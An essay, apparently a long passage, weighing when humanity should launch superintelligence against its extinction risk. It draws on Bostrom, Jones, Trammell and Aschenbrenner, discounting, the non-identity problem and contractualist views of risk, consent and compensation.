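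Bostrom answered similar complaints in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but he thinks it should have some influence in a "moral parliament", where different moral theories share control over a decision. Philosophers normally work out what each theory implies, and the paper states that its analysis supports no particular policy. But its comparison with surgery lacks that qualification. A patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while a failed launch would also kill people who would rather have waited and prevent anyone from being born afterwards.

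Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. One LessWrong reader assumed a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year. A purely self-interested person with 40 years left would wait eight months and could expect to live about 1,120 years. If that person gave up a tenth of this life expectancy for the sake of future people, they could wait 11 years, which would reduce the risk from 19 percent to about 6 and still leave them a life expectancy of about 1,008 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had earlier found that selfish actors should accept riskier launches than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

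People now alive also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit, a LessWrong commenter, pointed out that they want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. Bostrom replied that concern for parents works against concern for children, that AI could help people understand the world, and that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk. He concedes a good deal with this last reply, because if living people want humanity to continue, that wish is one of their interests, and a person-affecting view has no obvious reason to exclude it.

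Another reader used a footnote in the paper to show why breaking even is not enough. In it, Bostrom writes that the risk could also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Hardly anyone would permit a procedure that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Yet in the simplest model, it is as good as a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, and it is better for future generations because some people survive.

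Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The figure shows only when life expectancy rises under certain assumptions, and his later models include other considerations. He added that people may reasonably object more to deliberately killing a random group than to letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. The killing would also lead to extremely unequal outcomes for survivors and victims. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, and to doubt that life expectancy alone can determine when to launch.

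Several commenters added that a failed launch might be worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. If failure meant 1,400 bad years instead of death, each as bad as a year after success would be good, the break-even risk for someone with 40 years left would drop from 97 percent to about 49 percent.

Others asked why people should rely on superintelligence to live longer. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine, or in preserving bodies at low temperatures for later revival, would justify a longer wait. But he thinks progress against ageing has been slow, and very few people choose preservation. One critic noted that the paper shows how such advances would change the best date without estimating how likely they are. Without that estimate, a long delay may look worse than it is.

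### Do old and poor people want to hurry?

The conflict Bostrom describes is between people's interests, which he warns may differ from their stated wishes. For example, an old person may doubt that AI will cure ageing, or care mainly about grandchildren. A poor person may expect the rich to keep the benefits.

There is little direct evidence about what these groups want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences about AI regulation, finds that age, education and income all predict people's answers. But people's attitudes to regulation don't show when they would want superintelligence launched. Someone might support strict rules to delay it, or to make it safe enough to launch early. A better survey would ask people of different ages, incomes and states of health to choose between launch dates, with a stated risk and a stated chance of receiving the benefits.

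Haggstrom predicts that if researchers asked average people how much risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, most would reject even 1 percent and find the question absurd. Another LessWrong post, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, predicts pressure in the other direction, arguing that old people hold much of the political power in Western countries and would have an extra incentive to rush once AI began to produce promising medical results. Both predictions are plausible, and they could both be true if most citizens were more cautious than the people who govern them.

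## What is owed to people who do not yet exist?

Old and young people today can argue about when to launch superintelligence, but people born in 2150 can't join the argument, offer anything in return for a later date, or refuse to sign an agreement. If everyone now alive agreed to launch next year at a 50 percent risk of extinction, full cooperation would ensure that the launch happened, not prevent it.

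Promises among living people don't guarantee that future people will get what they are owed. If A promises B to set aside resources for later generations, B can release A from the promise, so two honest parties can both change their minds without breaking the agreement. Bargaining rules don't help either, because people who don't exist yet can't make the talks fail.

### The best date for humanity as a whole

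Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 50 percent and falls continuously at 10 percent a year. In Bostrom's model, a living person with 40 years left does best to wait 9.5 years. The impersonal answer differs from this person-affecting one because vastly more people might live later than are alive now, so the chance that humanity survives at all matters most.

Waiting still has a cost on this view, because a war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity before the launch. Let h be the yearly chance of such a disaster, k the rate at which launch risk falls and P the launch risk. If a successful launch ends all other dangers, the chance of surviving a wait of T years and then the launch is

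e^(−hT) × (1 − P).

Another year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by about kP. It also brings a chance h of losing a future that would have followed with probability 1 − P. The gain and the cost are equal when

k × P = h × (1 − P), or P = h / (k + h).

If h is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should launch when the risk is about 1 percent, which takes some 39 years.

This is the same rule as for one person, with extinction in place of death. Each year, the person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5 percent chance of dying, while humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of dying out, so humanity can be more patient.

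| Wait | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives | Life expectancy of someone with 40 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50.0% | 700 |
| 9.5 years | 19.3% | 79.9% | 899 |
| 20 years | 6.8% | 91.4% | 807 |
| 30 years | 2.5% | 94.6% | 666 |
| 39 years | 1.0% | 95.2% | 548 |

Waiting 20 years would leave the living person's life expectancy about a tenth below the best available, yet it would achieve three quarters of the possible improvement in humanity's chance of survival. The last 19 years of waiting are much harder to defend to people now alive, because they lower that person's life expectancy by another 259 years and raise the chance of survival by less than 4 percentage points. The conflict is also milder than the table suggests, since the world's actual death rate would justify waiting about 21 years for the sake of the living alone.

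The impersonal date depends mainly on the background risk, which nobody knows. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. The best wait would be at least 107 years if natural causes were the only other danger, but 17 years if the background risk were 1 percent a year.

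The calculation follows a 2021 model by Binder, which also shows how safety research could backfire. A government that fears nuclear war might face a 1 percent yearly risk to its own survival, so it would launch advanced AI once the risk from AI fell to 9 percent. If a new technique cut that risk from 12 percent to 8, the government would launch, although humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1 percent. Full cooperation would let other countries prevent this, perhaps by promising the government protection in exchange for a delay.

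In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered a different loss from waiting. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so each year of delay wastes resources that could have supported an enormous number of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of 10 million years wastes only 1 percent of it. An impersonal utilitarian should therefore accept such a delay to reduce existential risk by a little over one percentage point. He added that utilitarians who count only existing people have much more reason to care about speed.

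Such a reduction would justify a delay of at most 10 million years, and the best wait may be far shorter. If each year of delay wasted a billionth of the future and had no other downside, the rule above would give a wait of 177 years. By then the launch risk would be 1 in 100 million, and further research could barely reduce it. This assumes that safety research keeps reducing the risk at the same rate for nearly two centuries. If some of the risk can't be removed, there is no point in waiting once research has removed the rest.

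All these figures also assume that a successful launch makes humanity safe for good. Harris, in *Summary*, describes a challenge by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that reducing risk now has only modest value if later risks stay high. If humanity has a 20 percent chance of dying out every century, it can expect to survive four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise that number to five, which is a great benefit but not an astronomical one. A launch that left background risk at 0.1 percent a year would not improve humanity's chances of survival and would only add its own danger. The impersonal case for ever launching therefore holds only if superintelligence makes the world permanently safer or much better.

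### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones compares extinction risk with economic growth by imagining an AI system that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society must decide how long to run it.

An average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Let v be this multiple, g the growth rate and δ the yearly risk. Another year of AI costs δ × v and brings a gain of g, so society should stop when

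v = g / δ,

which is 10 in this case. The multiple v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra goods. How fast it rises depends on γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Value of γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
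| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, society accepts a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth brings limited happiness, and society stops much sooner. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ falls to 5, below 6, so society should not run the system at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds very little tolerance of extinction risk when γ is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

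Counting future people changes nothing in this model. They would share in both the higher income and the loss, so their number cancels out of the comparison. An impersonal view therefore favours caution only if a risk taken now puts more at stake for future people than it offers them.

In his other model, Jones lets AI extend life. Society chooses once whether to adopt AI at a one-time risk of extinction or never adopt it. The table shows the highest extinction risk society would accept if γ is 2 and AI would immediately bring infinite consumption.

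| Weight on the future | Lifespans unchanged | Life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounting | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Much less discounting | 3.1% | 91.2% |

If AI only makes people richer, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk. But if AI also doubles lifespans, caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

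That last figure depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the birth rate stays fixed, so longer lives also mean a larger population. In Jones's simpler example, the same number of people are born every year and each lives twice as long. The population doubles, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50 percent for this. But if people had half as many children, the total number of years lived would stay the same, and the argument would justify no risk. The second assumption is that society can't wait. If it could adopt the same technology 40 years later at a 1 percent risk, later generations would get nearly all of the benefit with little of the danger. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety is still improving.

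### What the living should pay for safety

Much of the spending that would protect future people is already justified by its benefits to people alive today. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value of roughly $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of output per person.

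In his main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. A society that gives no weight to future generations should then spend 15.8 percent of its output on safety in each of the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but in a third of the cases it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The result depends largely on the size of the risk and how much of it spending can remove. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level in the main case would fall from 15.8 percent to 5.9 percent.

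He then added one future generation as large as the present population, and valued each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American. The best level of spending rose from 15.8 to 29.5 percent, but the remaining risk fell only from 0.67 to 0.56 percent, because the most effective measures were already funded. People who disagree about future generations could therefore agree on a large safety budget and argue only about the last part of it. They would find it harder to agree on a launch date, because an impersonal view can quadruple the wait.

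### Could faster growth make later generations safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who care about the long-term future should often welcome faster technological progress. Their argument is strongest for dangers that come from living with a technology, such as nuclear weapons. Suppose humanity faces a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction until better technology makes the world safe. If that takes 30 years, humanity has a 74 percent chance of surviving. If progress is twice as fast, it takes 15 years and the chance is 86 percent. Stopping progress halfway would be the worst choice, because the danger would never end.

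Progress also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who balances consumption against safety. In their model, risk rises at first, while people are poor and want new goods, and later falls as they spend more on protection. Economists have described a similar curve for pollution. In one simulation, the yearly risk is now 0.1 percent, peaks in about 25 years and then declines, which gives humanity a 65 percent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe forever. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise this chance by 0.7 percentage points.

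The result depends mainly on γ. If γ is above 1, the planner reduces risk fast enough for humanity to have a chance of lasting indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, people's desire to consume more stays so strong that catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

Launching superintelligence poses a different kind of danger, because the risk comes from making the transition rather than from how long humanity stays where it is. Suppose humanity must carry out ten experiments that each have a 3 percent chance of killing everyone. Its chance of survival is 74 percent however fast it carries them out. If haste raises the risk of each experiment to 5 percent, the chance of survival falls to 60 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress can raise risks of this kind, though it may also lower them if one safety measure can cover several experiments.

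*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025 version) models a planner who sets safety policy perfectly, which real governments do not. It concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. That is a good reason not to stop all technology for the sake of future people, but a much weaker reason to hurry the one launch that could kill everyone, especially when safety research is making it less dangerous each year.

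### Discounting later people

Economists usually give less weight to benefits that arrive later. The standard formula comes from the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who studied in 1928 how much a nation should save:

r = ρ + η × g.

Here r is the yearly rate at which an extra dollar loses value in the calculation, and g is the growth rate of consumption. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, as γ does in Jones's models. The term ρ is pure time preference, now applied to other people's lives as well as one's own.

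The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed over these numbers in their work on climate change. Stern set ρ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and growth at 1.3 percent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. Nordhaus used roughly 1.5 percent for ρ, 2 for η and 2 percent for growth, which gives 5.5 percent. Preventing $1 trillion of damage in 100 years is worth about $250 billion today at Stern's rate and less than $5 billion at Nordhaus's.

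Growth is a good reason to discount future money. If AI raised consumption by 10 percent a year, people would be 6.7 times richer after 20 years. With η at 2, an extra dollar would then do about as much good as 2 cents today, so it would be perverse to deprive poor people now to leave money to their rich grandchildren. But this reasoning applies to extra dollars for people who will exist anyway. Extinction would take away their whole lives, and growth is no reason to care less about that, so the dispute over discounting extinction is about ρ.

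Ramsey called pure time preference, which gives well-being less weight merely because it comes later, "ethically indefensible", and many philosophers agree. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, one life today would count for as much as about 2.6 million lives in 500 years. Stern accepted a rate of 0.1 percent only to allow for the chance that humanity would go extinct.

Nordhaus replied that a government should respect the impatience people show when they save and borrow. That is reasonable when people decide about their own money, but less convincing when somebody else bears the loss, because a person's impatience to buy a new car is a poor guide to what they may justifiably do to someone living in 2300.

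A better argument for time preference is that impartiality can require too much sacrifice from the living. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that in a simple model with a 4 percent return on investment, Stern's parameter values imply that people should save 97.5 percent of their income. But raising η from 1 to 2 halves that figure without giving later lives less weight. Others defend time preference by arguing that people owe more to their own children than to distant strangers. Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen answered in 1992 that such ties may justify giving extra weight to one's own family, but that the ties don't weaken by a fixed percentage each year.

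Time preference can matter as much for the launch date as the choice between the person-affecting and impersonal views. Suppose life after a successful launch is so much better than life now that the years before it barely count. An impatient planner then treats ρ like an additional yearly risk and launches when

P = (h + ρ) / (k + h + ρ).

At a discount rate of 1 percent, humanity's best wait before launch falls from 39 years to 16. At 3 percent it falls to 7.5 years, less than the 9.5 years that is best for a patient person with 40 years left to live. Someone who claims to speak for all future generations but discounts them at 3 percent could therefore launch sooner than someone who cares only about the living.

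### Can a choice wrong people who owe their existence to it?

Suppose the people now alive adopt a permanent constitution that leaves all land and energy to their own heirs. In 2200 most people are tenants without a vote. Their lives are worth living, but much worse than they could have been.

It seems obvious that the founders have treated these tenants badly, but Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why this is hard to explain. If a couple conceives even a month later, they have a different child. A new constitution or launch date would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations almost none of the same people would exist. Under a fairer constitution, other people would be alive in 2200 instead of the tenants, so the tenants can't complain that the founders made them worse off. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It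 is a serious difficulty for the person-affecting view, which gives no grounds for objecting on behalf of people whose existence depends on the choice.

One reply is to drop the requirement that a bad choice be bad for some particular person. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off. This explains the case of the tenants well, but it doesn't cover choices that change how many people there are. Adding up everyone's well-being would cover them, but it can favour a larger population whose members are much worse off. If 10 billion people have a well-being of 80 each, the total is 800 billion. If 100 billion people have 10 each, it is a trillion. With enough people, the larger population would count as better even if their lives were barely worth living. Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion". Maximising average well-being avoids it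 but implies that adding a happy person is bad if that person is even slightly less happy than average.

The philosopher Caspar Hare suggests thinking of people by the positions they occupy. An official who makes drivers wear seat belts changes who has accidents, but can still aim to make accident victims better off, whoever they turn out to be. Founders could likewise aim to benefit "the people of 2200". This fits how governments already plan schools and pensions for children not yet born.

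Other philosophers appeal to rights. If everyone has a right to a say in the laws they live under, the founders wronged the tenants even though they didn't make them worse off. A critic can reply that the tenants might gladly give up this right, since they would otherwise not exist. But people can be glad to be alive and still object to how others have treated them, as the child of an enslaved couple could object to slavery. A few philosophers, including David Boonin, accept that the founders did not wrong the tenants. This view is consistent, but hard to believe in a case this extreme.

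The tenants can complain on the basis of their rights or positions because they exist. If a failed launch kills everyone, there will be no people in 2200 with bad lives or violated rights. Only an impersonal view counts the lives that never happened as a loss in themselves. Somebody could therefore believe that we have a strong duty not to leave later generations a bad world, but no duty to make sure those generations exist. A planner who is unsure which of these views is right has good reason to choose something like the 20-year wait, which protects most of humanity's chances and requires a moderate sacrifice from the living.

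### Who could act for later generations?

Each generation inherits laws and debts that it didn't choose, but it can usually change them once the people who made them have died. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but not use it up, and that every law should expire after 19 years. He estimated that most of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead by then.

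Superintelligence could remove this natural limit. If the parties to the early deals described above programmed AI systems to carry out the terms even against their owners' wishes, those systems could keep doing so after every owner was dead. Later people would live under rules they had never accepted and could not repeal. This would be a burden even if the rules were good, because the people who wrote them would have known less than their successors.

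One remedy is to appoint trustees to represent future people. Suppose a trustee who wants to maximise humanity's chance of survival bargains over the launch date with living people who have 40 years left. If the trustee has a veto, failure to agree means no launch, so the living keep their 40 years and humanity eventually dies out from background risk. The Nash bargaining solution then gives a wait of about 15 years and a launch risk of 11 percent. If the trustee can only advise, the living can launch after 9.5 years without its agreement, and no later date makes them better off, so the trustee gains nothing from bargaining.

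Real trustees for future generations have mostly had weak positions. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term. Hungary appointed a commissioner in 2008 and merged the office into that of a general ombudsman in 2012. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can criticise public bodies and make recommendations but can't block their decisions.

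Courts have more power, but they generally need a living claimant. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that a climate law left too much of the emissions reduction until after 2030, and parliament tightened the law within months. The court based its ruling on the freedom of young people who had brought the case. Nobody could bring a similar case for people who would never exist because of a failed launch.

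A trustee also needs instructions. One who follows the total view might ask for the largest possible population, while one who represents only people who will actually exist might not object to extinction. The living would have to decide what they owe to later people before appointing a trustee, who could only enforce that decision. A modest mandate, such as keeping extinction risk low and important choices reversible, would probably attract the widest support.

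Reserving a share for future people requires less judgement. The living could put part of the gains from AI beyond their own reach, in a fund or as unclaimed resources. Norway does roughly this with its oil money. Its government aims to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3 percent a year, and leave the capital for later. Such funds can fail, as Nauru's did. The island's phosphate trust held more than a billion Australian dollars around 1990, but bad investments and government borrowing had consumed most of it by the mid-2000s. Mining had also ruined most of the island's land.

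Later people are likely to be richer, so it often makes more sense to reserve things that growth can't replace, such as energy, matter and unclaimed space, than to reserve money. If the living reserved 90 percent of the reachable stars, an equal division of the rest would still give each of 8 billion people at least 12.5 million stars. People with satiable values would hardly notice, though someone with linear values would lose nine tenths of what they wanted.

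A finite reserve cannot be divided equally among an endless series of generations, because each share would be zero. If every generation used a tenth of what remained, the first would get 10 percent of the original reserve, the tenth 3.9 percent and the fiftieth less than 0.1 percent. People alive today would have to choose how far ahead to plan, or limit each generation to using what better technology could make up for.

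Expiry dates avoid some of these problems because nobody has to guess what later people will want. An agreement on voting rights or ownership could lapse after 30 years unless the people then alive renewed it. But letting an agreement lapse can't reverse everything done under it, such as using up a resource or launching an AI system that kills everyone.

Long lives would also weaken expiry dates. Jefferson counted on the founders dying. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, 8 billion founders would outvote everyone born later for about 97 years at 80 million births a year, and for more than 600 years at 10 million. They could renew their privileges every 30 years in free elections. An expiry clause would protect later generations better if renewal also required a separate majority among people born since the signing. The founders would have to accept that condition at the start, when only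 they could vote.

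## When is it fair to expose people to a risk?

Most of the 8.2 billion people now alive could at least say no to a gamble that somebody takes today, but people born in 2200 can't. Suppose a launch of superintelligence gives the average person a 1 percent chance of dying. That average could arise in three very different situations.

| Case | What happens | Number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Known victims | 82 million people, whose names are already on a list, die | 82 million |
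| Separate risks | Each person has a 1% chance of dying, independently of everyone else | Almost certainly within 30,000 of 82 million |
| Shared risk | There is a 1% chance that everyone dies | 8.2 billion or none |

The expected number of deaths is 82 million in all three cases, so that number alone gives no reason to prefer one to another. But *Evaluating risky prospects* (Bovens 2014) uses a similar example about contaminated food to show that other reasonable concerns lead to conflicting rankings of such cases.

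Bovens counts life as 1 and death as 0. To represent a dislike of uneven results, he takes the square root of each value, averages the roots, and squares that average. If 99 percent of people live and 1 percent die, the ordinary average is 0.99 and the adjusted one is 0.99², or about 0.98. He applies this adjustment across people or across possible outcomes, depending on the concern.

Suppose a safety measure would remove the risk but reduce everyone's well-being by the same fraction. The table shows the largest reduction worth accepting under Bovens's method.

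| Concern | Known victims | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths only | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Equal prospects (ex ante) | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Equal outcomes (ex post) | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Avoiding a catastrophe | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Sparing individuals a gamble | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Equality of outcomes favours the shared risk because nobody is worse off than anyone else if everyone dies. Few people would find that comforting, so equality of outcomes is almost certainly not the only thing that matters. The last row favours known victims because everyone, including the victims, knows what will happen to them. Bovens thinks this reason would be inhumane in food safety but makes sense in some other cases. For example, an exam that reliably picks the best candidates is better than one that leaves much to chance, even though it gives weak candidates no hope.

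The table leaves out later generations. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, so it would recover from 82 million deaths in little more than a year, but it could never recover from extinction. If 100 billion people would otherwise live in the future, the expected loss from the shared risk is 1 billion of those lives as well as the 82 million. On an impersonal view, the shared risk is then about 13 times as bad as either of the other cases.

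### Fair chances and the number of deaths

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities leaves out the value of a fair chance. Suppose two patients need the same kidney. A doctor can give it to one of them outright or toss a coin. One patient lives either way, and the outcome is equally good whichever patient that is, so expected utility theory implies that the two options are equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both patients a chance. He therefore rejected Harsanyi's assumption that society's ranking must follow expected utility theory.

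Diamond's argument explains why separate risks seem fairer than known victims. About 82 million people die in both cases, but with separate risks everyone has a chance of surviving. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that being denied a fair chance is a harm, and that the doctor should include it when comparing the outcomes. This reply saves the theory, but somebody then has to decide how bad that harm is compared with a death.

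Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that a preference for equal risks conflicts with a wish to avoid catastrophes. Suppose two people face independent risks of death of p + e and p − e. Making both risks equal to p raises the chance of no deaths by e² and the chance of two deaths by e², and lowers the chance of exactly one death by 2e². If u(n) is the value a planner gives to an outcome with n deaths, the planner prefers equal risks only if

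u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1).

This planner would rather take an even chance of zero or two deaths than accept one death for certain. Someone who especially wants to avoid large disasters has the opposite preference.

The conflict becomes extreme on a global scale. A planner who follows Keeney's inequality for every number of deaths must prefer the shared risk to both other cases, because its possible death tolls are as far apart as they can be. The planner's wish to treat people equally would then lead them to gamble with extinction.

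Planners can resolve this conflict by judging fairness on more than the number of deaths. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), a later paper by Keeney and Robert Winkler, separately counts the loss of life, the fairness of people's prospects and the fairness of the outcome. A planner can then consistently rank separate risks above known victims, and a shared risk below both.

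*Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) provides some evidence about which concern is stronger in practice. It compares the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N with an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. If N is large, the independent risks kill nobody 37 percent of the time, one person 37 percent of the time and two or more people 26 percent of the time. Most of the people surveyed leaned towards avoiding catastrophe, which favours the single certain death. But nobody knew who the victim would be, so everyone had the same chance of dying under either option. The result suggests that people dislike the possibility of more deaths, but it isn't evidence that they would sacrifice someone whose name they knew.

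### Can the risk be justified to each person?

Many philosophers object to adding up harms across people at all. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an action is right only if it can be justified to every individual it affects. It implies that we should save one person's life rather than spare any number of others a mild headache, because no one with a headache has as strong a complaint as the person who would die.

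This theory's implications are less clear when nobody knows who will be harmed. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses the philosopher Johann Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. The table measures well-being on a scale where death is 0, life with a paralysed leg is 8 and full health is 10.

| Vaccine | Effect | Expected well-being |
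|---|---|---|
| Paralysing | Every child lives but loses the use of one leg | 8 for each child |
| Separate risks | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 9.99 for each child |
| Known victims | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 identified children die | 10 for most, 0 for the identified children |

Ex post contractualists compare the complaints people will have once the results are known. With separate risks, some children are practically certain to die, and each of them will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. The paralysing vaccine is therefore the right choice.

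Frick defends the ex ante version, which discounts each complaint by the chance that the harm will happen. He points out that if we cared only about a single child, we would clearly choose 9.99 over 8 for her. The same is true of every other child, so we could tell each family afterwards that we did what was best for their child. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

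Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it. He imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either kill the one in the weakest box or injure the other 25, leaving each of them with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If we can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists agree that we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage can expect a well-being of 9.62 if the villain kills one person and 9.52 if he injures 25. Under the ex ante version, we should then let him kill, and Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that difference. With fewer than 20 others, we should save the person in the weakest box under the same version, so it in effect adds up small injuries until they outweigh a death.

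Taken strictly, the ex post version would rule out driving and most other useful activities. If enough people drive, some of them will kill pedestrians, and a dead pedestrian's complaint is stronger than any one driver's complaint about having to walk.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) proposes discounting complaints for objective risk but not for our ignorance. The person in the weakest box would then have a full complaint, because the shot is sure to kill them whether or not we know who they are. This works well for the hostage case but is hard to apply to superintelligence. Before anybody switches a system on, its design may largely determine whether it would kill everyone. A 1 percent risk would then mostly reflect our ignorance, and people would have either a full complaint or almost none, without knowing which.

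None of these versions explains why extinction would be especially bad. A person's complaint against dying is no stronger if everyone else dies too, and contractualists exclude impersonal losses such as the absence of future people. The ex ante version therefore treats separate risks and a shared risk alike. An ex post contractualist who considered the chance that anyone would die could even prefer the shared risk, because it has a 99 percent chance of killing nobody. Contractualists who want to give extinction more weight need some value besides individual complaints.

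### What could justify the exposure?

Actual consent is the clearest justification for exposing someone to danger. A patient who agrees to dangerous surgery can't reasonably complain that the surgeon took a risk. Consent could also justify risks that fall only on volunteers, but nobody can opt out of a shared risk. Even if 99.9 percent of the world agreed to it, 8.2 million people would face a danger they had refused. About 2 billion people are also under 15, too young to give valid consent to such a risk.

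Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking because the patients would almost certainly agree. Launching an advanced AI might have a similar justification if it was clearly in everyone's interest. A 1 percent risk of death lowers the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left by about five months, so a modest improvement in medicine could more than make up for it. But we could ask most people, so it is strange to rely on a guess about what they would say. People of different ages would also answer differently, as might people with the same prospects but different attitudes to risk.

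A majority vote avoids giving one person a veto over everyone else. It suits the shared risk best, because everyone needs a single decision and those who vote for the risk also bear it. It is a very bad way to decide when the victims are known in advance, because the 99 percent who are safe could vote to sacrifice the other 1 percent without risking anything themselves. A vote within one country would partly share this problem if its voters took most of the gains from a launch and left the rest of the world with only the danger.

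Sharing the benefits, which Bostrom and colleagues favour as a general aim, would remove that complaint. People accept many risks from traffic and power stations partly because they use roads and electricity themselves. But if people never agreed to the exchange, the benefit may be too small to make up for the risk. American agencies value a life at $10 million. At that rate, paying everyone in the world for a 1 percent risk of death would cost $820 trillion, or nearly seven years of world output. Poor people would accept smaller payments because they need the money more, so a company that paid each person the lowest acceptable price would spend the least by endangering the poorest.

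Supporters of a launch can also point out that without it, people will die whom it could have saved. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of the world's yearly deaths, it would save 82 million lives in just over 13 years. This is a serious argument, especially if there is no safer way to get the same medicine. But most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others who need organs. The comparison applies fully when the victims are known, since they die so that others can benefit. It is weaker when everyone faces the same risk, because each person who might be killed might also be saved. Even then, people who would rather wait for a lower risk can ask why they should accept the higher one.

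### Where compensation can work

Courts usually deal with accidents by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. Money can replace a house or support someone who can no longer work. When someone dies, it can help their family, which may be what the victim would have wanted, but it can't benefit the victim.

Insurance for families could work well if each person's risk were separate. Paying $100,000 to the family of each of the 82 million victims would cost $8.2 trillion, or about $1,010 per survivor. The survivors could afford this, since the total is about 7 percent of annual world output. If the risk were shared, a catastrophe would leave no families to receive the money and no insurers or courts to pay it out.

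People can also receive money before the risk is taken and spend it while they are alive. This pays them for bearing the danger rather than for dying. It is common in dangerous jobs, though it would be of little use to people already known to have only a week to live. If everyone in the world is exposed, the money has to come from other exposed people, so it can only compensate those who gain little from the launch at the expense of those who gain more.

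*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante version of contractualism fails to explain why society owes victims compensation for the harm they suffer. Under that version, people who are harmed have no complaint if taking the risk was in their interest at the time. This is a weakness, because most people think that someone injured by a vaccine deserves help even if everybody was right to take it.

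Liability can make companies more careful about disasters they could never pay for, as long as smaller accidents happen first. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for AI accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor accident. The expected toll from the disaster is 100 deaths, or $1 billion at $10 million per death. To make the company bear that cost, a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages for the minor accident.

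Few companies could pay so much, so a government would have to require insurance before the launch. The insurer would have good reason to inspect the system, but might refuse to cover the system at any price. The American nuclear industry's insurance pool covers only about $16 billion per accident, and the law limits the operators' liability beyond that. Liability also does nothing to prevent a disaster with no smaller accident before it.

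### Local burdens and the votes on data centres

AI already places burdens on people who did not agree to them, although these are tiny compared with a risk of extinction. People who live near a data centre may face noise, traffic and pressure on their water supply, while most of the people who use its AI or own shares in it live elsewhere. This is closer to the case of known victims than to a shared risk, because everyone can see in advance who will bear the burdens.

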